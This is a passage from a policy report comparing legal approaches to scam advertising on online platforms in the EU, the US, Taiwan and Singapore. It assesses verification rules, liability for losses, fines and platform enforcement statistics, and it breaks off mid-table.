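Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to show users an advertiser's name, but not to check that the name is true. Article 30 is stricter for online marketplaces, meaning platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders. Before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must collect the trader's name, address, payment account details and proof of identity. It must also make best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. A small trader on an EU marketplace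 may therefore face a stricter identity check than someone who spends €10,000 on advertisements for a cryptocurrency scheme.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it knows. Article 8 prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. A rule requiring platforms to verify advertisers fits these limits more easily than one requiring them to inspect every advertisement for fraud, because verification concerns the platform's own customers.

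The EU's highest court has also found a verification duty in data protection law. *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, concerned an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser was the person described. It also held that the site could not use the protection for hosting services to avoid its data protection duties.

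The judgment helps people whom an advertisement falsely describes in intimate terms. It probably does less against investment scams, because a deepfake of a banker uses his face and voice, which are not usually "sensitive" data in law. That category covers matters such as health, religion and sex life. Lawyers may still test how far the reasoning extends to paid advertisements on social media.

### Platform liability in EU payments law

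The EU has gone further in its Payment Services Regulation, which combines a licence check with liability for losses. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the regulation on 27 November 2025.

Under the agreement, anyone who advertises financial services on a very large platform or search engine must show the platform that they have permission to offer those services, are exempt, or are acting for someone who has permission. This resembles Ofcom's H2. The main difference is that H2 is a measure in a code, which a platform may replace with something else, while an EU regulation is binding law.

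The agreement also lets a payment firm that has reimbursed a customer for fraud recover money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This spares victims from suing a technology company on their own and gives the claim to a business that handles thousands of similar cases.

The liability has two limits. First, a platform owes nothing for losses that occurred before anyone told it about the advertisement, so it may have to pay for few of the losses caused by a fraudster who runs many short-lived advertisements. Second, the bank can recover only what it has paid out. The agreement requires banks to refund customers when a fraudster poses as the bank, and makes them responsible for some other losses if they failed to take proper precautions. Someone who willingly sends money to a fake trading site may have no right to a refund, in which case the platform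 has nothing to repay.

The regulation includes a transition period of well over a year, so banks cannot yet use it against platforms. Its effect will depend partly on what counts as informing a platform. If a bank has to report each advertisement separately, fraudsters can replace advertisements faster than the bank can report them. The bank's position is much stronger if one report obliges the platform to look for copies.

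### Section 230 and paid advertisements in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, even if the service was paid to show it. If a fraudster writes an advertisement and a platform merely displays it, the victim usually cannot sue the platform over the advertisement's content.

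Section 230 does not protect a platform from liability for content it helps to create. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

That test matters more now that platforms offer AI tools for writing advertisements. In Jeff Horwitz's experiment, Meta's software suggested its own promise of a steady income. If a fraudster accepted such a line and a victim relied on it, Meta would struggle to argue that the words came entirely from someone else. Meta might reply that the fraudster supplied the false promise and the tool only rephrased it. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to such tools.

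*Calise v. Meta* (2024) shows how plaintiffs try to get around Section 230. Facebook users who had bought products from fraudulent advertisers argued that Meta had promised in its terms of service to act against such fraud. The appeals court for California and neighbouring states allowed their contract claims to continue, because breaking a promise is the platform's own conduct. It held that Section 230 barred their other claims, including negligence. The decision helps victims only if the platform has made such a promise, and a platform that fears these claims can promise less.

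Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, brought the other case after fraudsters used his image to promote cryptocurrency schemes. He argued that Meta was partly responsible for the content of the advertisements because its advertising software had helped to shape and assemble them. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, because the court needed evidence about what the software did. Section 230 often stops cases before the plaintiff can demand internal documents. The ruling allowed Forrest's case to reach that stage, but the judge did not find Meta liable.

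Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal law. In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million after the Justice Department investigated advertisements from Canadian online pharmacies that unlawfully sold prescription drugs to Americans. The sum covered both Google's revenue from the advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google lost more than it had earned from the advertisements. By then Google had also begun to require online pharmacies to be certified, which is a form of licence check. Prosecutors will rarely find evidence as strong as they had in this case, which showed that Google's staff knew about the advertisements and had helped some of the pharmacies.

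### American rules, lawsuits and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule took effect in April 2024 and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties from impersonators. It is useful against fraudsters the FTC can find, but many are abroad or use false names.

When the FTC adopted its impersonation rule, it also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover celebrity deepfakes. Another part of the proposal would have covered companies that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, will be used for unlawful impersonation. If this applied to advertising platforms, a report from Three UK about a fake support line would matter legally, because it would give the platform reason to know. The platform would probably still argue that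 Section 230 protected it.

States and territories have started to sue platforms under their own consumer protection laws. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profited from scam advertising. Meta denies the allegations. Section 230 also blocks state claims that treat a platform as the publisher of an advertisement, so these suits tend to focus on the company's own statements and decisions. For example, a state can argue that a platform misled the public if it told users it works hard to keep them safe while charging suspected fraudsters more to advertise. The state has to prove what the company knew, so leaked internal documents are especially useful as evidence.

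In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify sellers who complete at least 200 sales worth $5,000 or more in total within a year. Marketplaces must collect these sellers' bank details, tax numbers and contact information, and suspend those who do not comply. The Act covers sales of new or unused goods, not advertising. Like the EU's marketplace rule, it requires verification without making platforms responsible for everything their customers say.

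Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno proposed a similar law for advertising in early 2026. Their bill, the Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act, would require platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

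A state could also pass its own verification law. Such a law would regulate how a platform deals with its customers, so it should be less vulnerable to Section 230 than a law that made the platform liable for what an advertisement says. It could still be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing a law that required news websites to publish information about buyers of political advertising. Commercial advertising has less constitutional protection than political speech, and fraud has none, so a law limited to commercial advertisers would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

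### Who has to prove what

Suppose Harrow Vale Bond Services runs its fake bank advertisement for two days, and a victim sends the company £5,000. Each legal approach would lead to a different investigation.

| Legal design | What someone would have to prove | When the platform could carry the advertisement without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to run systems | The platform's systems were inadequate for the risk | Its systems were proportionate, but this advertisement got through |
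| Duty to verify identity | The advertisement ran before the required check | The company and its director passed the check |
| Duty to check licences | The advertiser had no permission and the platform did not check | The platform did not have to treat the advertisement as financial |
| Liability for losses, as the EU has agreed it | The platform knew, failed to act, and a bank refunded the victim | Nobody had told the platform before the victim paid |

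The duty to run systems is the hardest to enforce, because one advertisement proves very little. Ofcom would need to examine the platform's policies, staffing and results, and the platform holds most of that evidence. The draft code's administrative requirements would help, because a company that must record its targets and name a responsible executive will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about a problem.

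A verification duty is much simpler to enforce, because an inspector can pick 100 advertisers and ask the platform for its records of checking them. But a simple duty can encourage a platform to do only what the law requires. If the law requires a passport, the platform may collect passports and ignore obvious signs of fraud. Taiwan and Singapore, which have made platforms verify advertisers, provide a better test of whether such duties reduce scams.

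Liability for losses gives a platform the most freedom, since it can choose the combination of checks and detection that costs least. It also makes causation important. A victim may pay weeks after seeing an advertisement, following many messages on another service, and may not remember which advertisement it was. Ad libraries would help, but a bank would still need to connect one advertisement with one payment. Platforms may also respond to liability by removing anything that someone reports, which would let a dishonest business get its competitors' advertisements taken down.

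A duty to check licences and a duty to repay losses can make up for each other's weaknesses. A platform that has to check licences cannot wait for a complaint before acting on an unlicensed advertiser, and one that has to repay losses has a reason to act on complaints about advertisers who passed the check. The EU's payments agreement combines the two duties for finance, but neither the UK nor the United States has combined them.

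### How penalties compare with revenue

A maximum fine can far exceed the revenue at stake. A fine of 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $20 billion, if all of that revenue qualified. If the UK accounted for 5% of the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from the most obvious scam advertisements, its share would be $350 million.

But a company planning ahead will consider the fine it expects, not the largest one possible. If p is the chance of a fine in any year, F is its size, and R is the yearly revenue that the platform would lose by stopping the scams, the fine gives the platform a financial reason to act when:

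p × F > R

If R is $350 million, a $2 billion fine would have to come more often than once every six years to deter a platform. The maximum fine of $20 billion would need to come only once every 57 years. Ofcom could therefore deter a platform with rare but very large fines, or with smaller, regular ones, but fines that are both small and rare would not deter it. The cost of running the checks, and the loss of any honest advertisers they drive away, would raise the amount a fine has to exceed.

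Delay also weakens fines. If a case takes three years, a platform can collect three years of revenue before it pays. A regulator can allow for this by basing the fine on how long the breach lasted, as prosecutors did when they included several years of pharmacy advertising in their case against Google.

Liability for losses avoids some of these problems because the amount a platform owes grows with victims' losses. In the earlier example, victims lost $1.50 for every dollar that a fraudster spent on advertisements. A platform that had to repay all of those losses would lose 50 cents on each dollar of scam advertising it sold. It would break even if it repaid two-thirds of them, and if it repaid only a fifth, it would keep 70 cents of each dollar.

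The EU's version will probably fall well short of two-thirds for short-lived advertisements, because it excludes losses that occur before a report and losses that banks do not refund. It could come much closer for an advertiser whom people have already reported many times. If a platform had to pay for losses that followed a report about the advertiser, and not only a report about the particular advertisement, the repeat offenders that the FCA found on Meta's platforms would be the most expensive advertisers to keep.

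## What happened when Taiwan and Singapore required verification

Taiwan and Singapore are among the few places that make platforms verify every advertiser, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management. There is more evidence about the results in Taiwan, where the government counts scam advertisements and publishes victims' losses, and where Meta studied how the rule affected its business.

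### From financial advertisers to all advertisers

In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scams, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Platforms also had to remove a suspected investment scam within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 (under US$4,000) for each breach (Taipei Times, 2023). Many of the scams used the names of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

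Meta asked for more time, and the regulators agreed. Months later the regulators were still dissatisfied, so in 2024 they demanded that Meta verify every advertiser. Meta's staff wrote that the company would face a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, nearly 50 times the earlier penalty. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

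Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, and detailed rules followed on 30 November, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). The ministry enforces the rules on Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, TikTok and the messaging service LINE. Platforms had to verify advertisers and disclose their names from 1 January 2025, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners.

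### What platforms must check and disclose

Platforms have to identify both who commissions an advertisement and who pays for it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* lists the accepted methods. An advertiser can send a copy of an identity document and complete one other check, such as a one-time passcode, a bank account match, or a live video in which they hold the document and answer random questions. A company sends its registration certificate. An agent also has to prove that the client authorised it.

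These rules require more proof of identity than Ofcom's draft measure H1, but they do less to confirm whether an advertiser belongs to the brand in the advertisement. The fictional Harrow Vale Bond Services would probably pass their checks.

Users must be able to see who commissioned and who paid for an advertisement, though one name is enough if the platform has verified both parties and considers them low-risk. Under the draft rules described in Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* (2024), the disclosure would give an individual's legal name and area of residence, or a company's name and place of registration. Platforms would have to check this information at least four times a year.

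Advertisements must also disclose any deepfake or AI-generated likeness of a person. The platform asks the advertiser to declare this, but a fraudster with a fake video of Jensen Huang has no reason to declare it. The rule may still help the regulator, because a missing label is easier to prove than fraud.

The Act also places the duties on the platform where the public sees an advertisement, even if an outside company, such as an advertising network, supplied it. In that case, Ofcom's draft measure K1 would instead ask the platform to make all reasonable endeavours.

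A platform that learns of a suspected scam advertisement has 24 hours to remove or block it. It must also suspend the account for a reasonable period and give the police the advertiser's details. If it doesn't, it can be jointly liable with the advertiser for victims' losses. This liability is broader than the EU's planned version, which only lets a payment firm recover what it has refunded.

The Act protects platforms from claims for damage they cause by complying, for example by suspending an honest business. A platform therefore risks paying for a scam it leaves up but not for a legitimate advertisement it removes by mistake. This encourages platforms to remove advertisements quickly, even if that harms honest advertisers. The technology site King of Computer Media complains in *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) that Meta's AI locks people's accounts without giving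 them a way to appeal.

### The fines on Meta

Enforcement began slowly in Taiwan. Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, but that the digital ministry had not yet fined Meta. Police said Meta removed scams only after officers reported them, and described the work as an "endless loop".

The first fine came in May 2025, for two advertisements that did not show who was behind them (Taipei Times, 2025). A much larger fine followed in June for 23 more cases, which the ministry blamed on "a major systematic oversight" (Taipei Times, 2025). In August 2026 the ministry imposed two fines on one day, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

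| Date | Total fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NT$1 million | Two advertisements with no information about the advertiser or funder |
| June 2025 | NT$15 million | The same failure in 23 cases |
| August 2025 | NT$2.5 million | 77 advertisements still up after 24 hours |
| August 2026 | NT$10 million | One breach over AI-generated likenesses and one over the handling of scam advertisements |

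The August 2025 case was partly an administrative problem. Meta had removed about 95% of the advertisements that Taipei's city government reported, and the ministry's digital industries agency blamed the city's use of paper notices for those that remained, according to the Taipei Times. The ministry has since told central and local authorities to prioritise electronic notices. Meta said in September 2026 that it dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours.

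Before the verification rule, Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from advertisements that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products, or 18% of its advertising business there. Fines in 2025 came to about $590,000, equal to about 15 hours of that revenue.

Opposition legislators argued in September 2026 that the ministry was too lenient. They calculated an average fine of NT$31,000 per case and called on the ministry to impose the maximum of NT$100 million, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. But the fines Meta paid are a poor measure of the law's effect on its behaviour, because Meta had complied expecting to pay far more if it refused.

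Taiwan can also block a service that persistently breaks the rules. It blocked Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, on 4 December 2025 after the company refused to cooperate with the government's security demands. Fraud cases linked to the app were 80% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. A fall was expected because far fewer people could use the app, but it makes the threat of a block credible.

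### Why the government and Meta report such different results

In *United Against Fraud* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that scam advertisements have almost disappeared from its scans. Meta measured a much smaller effect from verification in its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore.

| What was measured | Starting point | Result | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment advertisements that the ministry detected | 77,484 in the peak week of 2024 | About 388 a week in June 2026 | 99.5% |
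| Identity impersonation advertisements that the ministry detected | 38,139 in the peak week of 2024 | About 670 a week in June 2026 | 98% |
| Scam advertisements in Meta's tests | Before verification | Immediately after verification | Up to 29% |

Both sets of results can be correct, because Meta's tests measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry's counts reflect everything that changed over about two years. If verification had cut the ministry's peak count of investment advertisements by 29%, about 55,000 a week would have remained. Most of the fall would then have had other causes.

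Measuring from the peak week exaggerates the fall the ministry reported, but only a little. Even if a normal week in 2024 had only a tenth as many investment advertisements as the peak week, the fall to 388 would still be 95%, and on the same assumption the fall in impersonation advertisements would be 82%. A more serious problem is that the ministry does not say when in 2024 the peaks occurred, so some of the decline may have happened before verification began in January 2025.

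The ministry's scanner, which has searched advertising platforms for known patterns of fraud since December 2023, also affects the result. The government shares these patterns with platforms, which use them to train their own detection software, according to a September 2026 statement from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Platforms are therefore likely to be best at removing the kinds of scam that the scanner recognises, and a new kind could escape both the scanner and the platforms' software.

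Fraudsters still try to advertise in Taiwan. Meta says it removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements there between January and mid-July 2026, or about 110,000 a week. The ministry's counts are much lower, perhaps because Meta removes most scams before the scanner detects them, or because the scanner checks for only a few types.

Another government count rose while the digital ministry's fell. Taiwan's financial regulator sent Google and Meta 20,379 scam reports in the first nine months of 2026, and the number rose each quarter, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙通報激增2萬件！金管會：與台股熱絡有關* (2026). That is about 520 a week, more than the 388 investment advertisements a week that the ministry detected in June. The regulator attributed the increase to a booming stock market, which attracts fraudsters, and to a new AI tool that finds more scams. The two counts use different methods, so the rise does not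 disprove the ministry's figures, but it suggests that investment scams were still common.

Taiwan introduced other measures around the same time as verification. A public reporting site opened on 30 September 2024 and had received 1.1 million reports by mid-July 2026. Officials confirmed about half of them as fraudulent. On average, the government asks platforms to remove more than 20,000 items a month.

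These measures reinforce each other, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall each one caused. When someone reports a scam, a platform that knows the advertiser's identity can remove the advertisement and make it harder for the advertiser to return. Without verification, the platform might remove only that one advertisement. Meta's 29% would not include this benefit if the benefit took months to appear. But the figure could overstate the effect today, because "up to 29%" was the best result and fraudsters may have since learned to pass the checks.

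Meta's documents suggest that many fraudsters either passed the checks or found a way around them. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares total amounts, unverified advertisers produced two-thirds of it, and permanently excluding them could have cut it by up to that much. A fall of 29% or less is well short of that, although "problematic" covers more than scams.

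In one case, a marketing company in Tainan ran many advertisements that impersonated investment experts. As a real local company, it could have passed an identity check. Meta closed its accounts, preserved the evidence and passed information to the authorities, who broke up the group. In 2026 Meta also began reviewing high-risk advertisers in Taiwan more closely, and the government asked platforms to look for accounts linked to those they had banned.

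### What happened to victims' losses

Police data on victims' losses is a better test than a count of detected advertisements, because it does not depend on a scanner recognising a scam. *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯, 2026) compares losses in July 2026 with those in August 2024.

| Type of fraud | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| All telephone and online fraud | −43% | −71% |
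| Fake investments | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyers who cheat online sellers | −84% | −84% |
| Romance scams that lead to investments | −40% | −46% |
| Impersonation of police or prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Online posts and single-page shops | +56% | +733% |

Losses from fake investments fell from NT$200–300 million a day to about NT$30 million. Advertising was an important route into these scams. In July 2024, 97.9% of fake-investment victims first saw the scam in an advertisement on Meta's platforms and 2.1% in one on Google, according to 警政署's *劉世芳：內政部公布打詐儀錶板 提升全民防詐意識* (2024). These figures add up to 100%, so the police may have counted only victims who came through advertisements.

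The fall in investment losses is therefore good evidence that Taiwan's campaign as a whole worked, but weaker evidence that verification did. Cases involving fake buyers fell just as much, even though those fraudsters typically contact people selling something online and do not need to advertise. The government also credits bank staff who question customers about suspicious payments, and faster warnings about suspect bank accounts.

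Data from Taichung, one of Taiwan's largest cities, gives an idea of how much payment-stage interventions matter. *中市警局大力度打詐作為 件數及財損降幅六都掄元* (許, 2026) reports that victims there lost NT$4.9 billion in the first ten months of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. Over the same period, the police and their partners, including banks and convenience stores, stopped another NT$1.1 billion from reaching fraudsters, almost a quarter of the amount lost.

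The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole fall in losses to verification. National losses in April 2026 were about NT$4.9 billion, 36% less than in April 2025, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026). Verification was compulsory in both months, so either its effect grew over time or other measures caused much of the fall.

Victims across Taiwan still lost more than NT$89.3 billion (nearly US$3 billion) in 2025, according to ETtoday新聞雲's *感情詐騙受害者不是笨 一六五勤務隊員透露真實心態* (2026). Taichung police said in November 2026 that fake-investment cases had recently started to rise again.

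Meta's services still featured in 14,073 fraud cases between January and April 2026, which the interior ministry put at 84% of the total. But police recorded almost that many cases of all kinds in April alone, so the 84% probably covers only cases that police linked to a particular platform. It may also include fraud that began with an unpaid post or a message.

### From investments to cheap fruit

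Investment scams declined while shopping scams increased. Some of the shopping scams offered farm produce, such as pomelos and passion fruit, at very low prices. The average loss per case rose more than fivefold.

Some fraudsters seem to have moved from advertisements to unpaid posts, which advertiser verification does not cover. Meta suspended more than 7,900 accounts on Threads, its social network, between June and late August 2026 over scams that offered free gifts or cheap goods. Other fraudsters still advertise but have changed what they offer. Online shopping accounted for 48% of the scam advertisements in a 2026 report by the anti-fraud company Gogolook, compared with 9.2% for finance and investment, according to 鉅亨網's *#詐騙 新聞*. Gogolook sells scam protection, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate one type of scam over another.

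This shift offset very little of the fall in total losses. For every NT$100 lost to fraud in August 2024, NT$29 was lost in July 2026. On the same scale, losses to shopping scams rose from roughly NT$0.30 to NT$2.60, or about 9% of the July 2026 total. That increase of NT$2.30 offset only about 3% of the fall in other losses. But shopping scams take small amounts from each victim, so the shift affected many more people than the amounts lost would suggest.

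### Singapore's codes and directives

Singapore reached universal verification by a different route. Its Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in 2023, lets the authorities set codes of practice for platforms and order them to act against criminal content. A code for e-commerce services took effect in June 2024 and covered advertisements on Facebook. Meta could at first verify only riskier sellers and advertisers, but would have to verify everyone if scams did not fall enough.

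Singapore's government had reason to concentrate on Meta. The police said in February 2024 that more than 90% of people defrauded through social media had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram.

In September 2025 Singapore's police ordered Meta to stop scammers from impersonating senior government figures on Facebook. The order covered advertisements, accounts and business pages, and required stronger facial recognition and faster handling of reports from users in Singapore. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million for non-compliance, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continued.

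The directive shows that Singapore did not consider identity checks sufficient. In December 2025, the country's home affairs ministry told Reuters that Meta's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". It asked Meta for a formal explanation.

Scams in Singapore declined after the first checks began. Police recorded 19,665 cases in the first half of 2025, about 26% fewer than a year earlier, and losses fell by about 13% to S$456 million. But these figures include scams that began with phone calls, messages and unpaid posts, and banks had also strengthened their controls. Cases in which scammers impersonated government officials nearly tripled over the same period, although many of these scams use phone calls. Verification may have contributed to the overall decline, but these totals cannot show by how much.

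Meta's result of up to 29% is more direct evidence because the company measured scam advertisements specifically, before and after verification. Reuters did not report separate results for Taiwan and Singapore or explain how Meta designed the tests.

### Advertisements that move to other countries

The same tests showed that reducing scam advertisements in one country can increase them in another. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the advertiser's campaign more often elsewhere. A Meta document from March 2025 said revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well."

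This displacement happens without any action by the fraudster. An advertiser can set a single budget for a campaign that covers several countries. Meta's software then bids in auctions wherever it predicts the best results for the money. If the advertiser cannot show advertisements in Taiwan, the software spends the whole budget in the remaining countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster spends $1,000 a day on advertising, $400 of it in Taiwan, and that victims in every country lose $1.50 for each dollar spent. After Taiwan requires verification, the software spends that $400 in other countries. It has already reached the most likely victims there, so victims lose only $1.20 for each extra dollar of advertising.

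| | Taiwan | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising before the rule | $400 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Advertising after the rule | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Victims' losses before | $600 | $900 | $1,500 |
| Victims' losses after | $0 | $1,380 | $1,380 |

Taiwan's losses from this fraudster disappear, but total losses fall by only 8%, and the platform still receives $1,000. This helps explain why Meta recovered much of the revenue it lost by complying, and why a rule in one country gives a platform little reason to reject the advertiser completely.

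A study that measures scams only in Taiwan will count an advertisement rerouted to another country as a success, and so will overstate how much the rule reduces fraud worldwide. To measure the full effect, a platform would have to follow the same advertisers across every country in their campaigns. Meta has the data to do this, but the documents Reuters described do not show what share of the blocked advertising moved.

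The share is probably well below 100%. A campaign aimed only at Taiwan can't move to another country unless the fraudster changes it, and a scam that uses a Taiwanese celebrity will work less well on people who have never heard of them. But AI makes scams easy to adapt, so this barrier is getting weaker.

Verification remains a reasonable choice for Taiwan, whose residents still see fewer scams. But countries without such a rule, including Japan, which decided against one, may receive some of the advertising that Taiwan rejects. Each new national rule then gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to adopt their own. In briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's staff warned that regulators in the newly affected countries were likely to crack down too. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said he could not determine whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

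A common rule would work better because fraudsters would have fewer countries to move their budget to. In the example, if every country in the campaign required verification and the fraudster could not pass, the advertising would stop and the platform would lose the full $1,000. Meta's staff similarly concluded in one analysis that fraudsters who have to verify in only one country "will shift their harm to other countries" unless platforms enforce verification globally.

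Countries would not need identical laws to get much of this benefit. They could require a platform to treat a failed check in one country as a warning sign everywhere, and to verify the advertiser before showing its campaign in other countries. An automatic worldwide ban would go too far, since an honest company might skip Taiwan's check because it sells little there. With a verification requirement instead, that company could prove its identity once and continue, while a fraudster who had avoided the check in Taiwan would face it again in the next country.

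## What platforms' enforcement figures show

Outsiders cannot follow a platform's advertisers from country to country, as Meta did in its tests. They mostly have to judge the platform by the totals it publishes, such as how many advertisements it removed and how many accounts it closed.

### What Google, Meta and TikTok report

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives worldwide totals for every kind of violation. Google suspended far more accounts in 2024 than in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google caught most of the accounts suspended in 2024 before they could show a harmful ad. The 2024 scam figures come from Google's *Ads Safety Report 2024*.

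| Google, worldwide | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion | +63% |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million | −36% |
| Scam advertisements blocked or removed | 415 million | 602 million | +45% |
| Accounts suspended for scams | About 5 million | About 4 million | −20% |

Scams made up 7% of the advertisements Google stopped in 2025. The rest broke other rules, such as those on trademarks, copyright or gambling.

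Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and closed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Scam centres are compounds in Southeast Asia and the Middle East where criminal groups run large-scale fraud. They also use messages and unpaid posts, so many of those accounts may never have bought an advertisement.

Meta removed 92% of the scam advertisements before anyone reported them. This is a much weaker claim than Google's claim that it stopped over 99% of bad advertisements before they ran. An advertisement that ran for a week without a complaint before Meta removed it would count towards Meta's 92%. Under Google's figure, up to 83 million advertisements could still have run before Google removed them.

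TikTok's figures for Taiwan are much smaller. Over six months, it removed 45,063 scam advertisements there after reports from the authorities, and acted against 784 advertisers, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

### Why removals can rise while users see more fraud

A platform may remove more scams because its detection has improved, because fraudsters submitted more, because each campaign contained more copies, or because the platform acted on weaker evidence. The total number of removals doesn't show which of these happened.

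Suppose a platform catches most scam advertisements before they run, and each one it misses gets 100 views.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisements submitted | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 500,000 |
| Removed before they run | 800,000 (80%) | 1,600,000 (84%) | 450,000 (90%) |
| Shown to users | 200,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Views | 20 million | 30 million | 5 million |

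In year 2, the platform can truthfully report removing twice as many scams and catching a larger share of them, even though users see 50% more scams. In year 3, removals fall by 72% and users see far fewer scams, perhaps because verification turned many fraudsters away.

Copies can greatly inflate advertisement counts. In 2025 Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages after reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that studies disinformation. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), the group linked those pages to about 5.9 million advertisements, about 225 per page. Google's 2025 totals work out to about 150 scam advertisements per account suspended over scams, up from about 83 in 2024.

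Counting advertisements makes slow enforcement look productive. A platform adds one to its total if it bans a fraudster after one advertisement, and 150 if it waits until there have been 150. A fraudster who fails verification and never submits an advertisement does not add to the total.

User reports are better evidence than removals because they depend on what people encounter. But Meta did not give the number of reports behind its 58% fall in reports, and reports could also fall because AI has made scams harder to recognise.

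The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to complain. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission said that Meta did not give users a simple way to report illegal content. In its December 2026 findings, which Meta rejects, the Commission criticised Meta's tools for reporting scam advertisements in particular. It also said that the risk from these advertisements had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments, which is hard to reconcile with a real halving of scams.

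### What a fall in suspensions could mean

Google suspended 14.3 million fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024 while expanding verification. Suspensions would fall if fraudsters without convincing documents gave up before opening an account, which would be good news. But suspensions would also fall if fraudsters had learned to pass the checks and Google's systems then treated them as trustworthy.

Google has also shifted towards blocking individual advertisements, according to TechCrunch's *Google is now targeting bad ads over bad actors*. In India, Google blocked nearly twice as many advertisements in 2025 as in 2024, while account suspensions fell from 2.9 million to 1.7 million. Some accounts that Google would once have suspended may now lose an advertisement but stay open.

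Fewer mistaken suspensions probably explain another part of the fall. Keerat Sharma, who runs advertising privacy and safety at Google, credited verification and more precise enforcement with the 80% cut in incorrect suspensions, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. That cut could explain the whole fall only if about 18 million of the suspensions in 2024, or 46%, were mistakes. Google has not suggested that its error rate was near that high.

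Suspensions that Google classifies as scam-related fell by about 1 million, or 7% of the total decrease from 2024 to 2025. The 2024 total was also unusually high. Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023, and almost twice as many in 2025.

Google could make these figures much easier to interpret by publishing how many applicants fail or abandon verification, and how many of the accounts it suspends for scams had already passed. If most of the suspended accounts had passed, the checks would need to be stricter, but if few had, Google would have good evidence for verifying advertisers before they run their first advertisement.

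### Better measures

The most useful figure would be prevalence by views, the share of advertisement views that are of scams. A platform can estimate it by having reviewers judge the advertisements in a random sample of views. If 100 of 10,000 sampled views were of scams, the true share would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. Even a very large platform could review a sample of that size every month.

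Meta already does this for other kinds of content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The report's overview has no equivalent figure for scam advertisements, although Meta promised in March to make its data on scams more comprehensive.

Prevalence estimates also have weaknesses. Meta attributed a late-2025 rise in its estimate for nudity on Instagram to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Reviewers can miss a scam if the advertiser uses cloaking to show them a harmless page. A platform therefore needs to publish its method and have someone independent check a sample of its decisions.

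Other measures would show how quickly a platform acts and how much harm gets through.

| Measure | What it would show | Who publishes something close to it |
|---|---|---|
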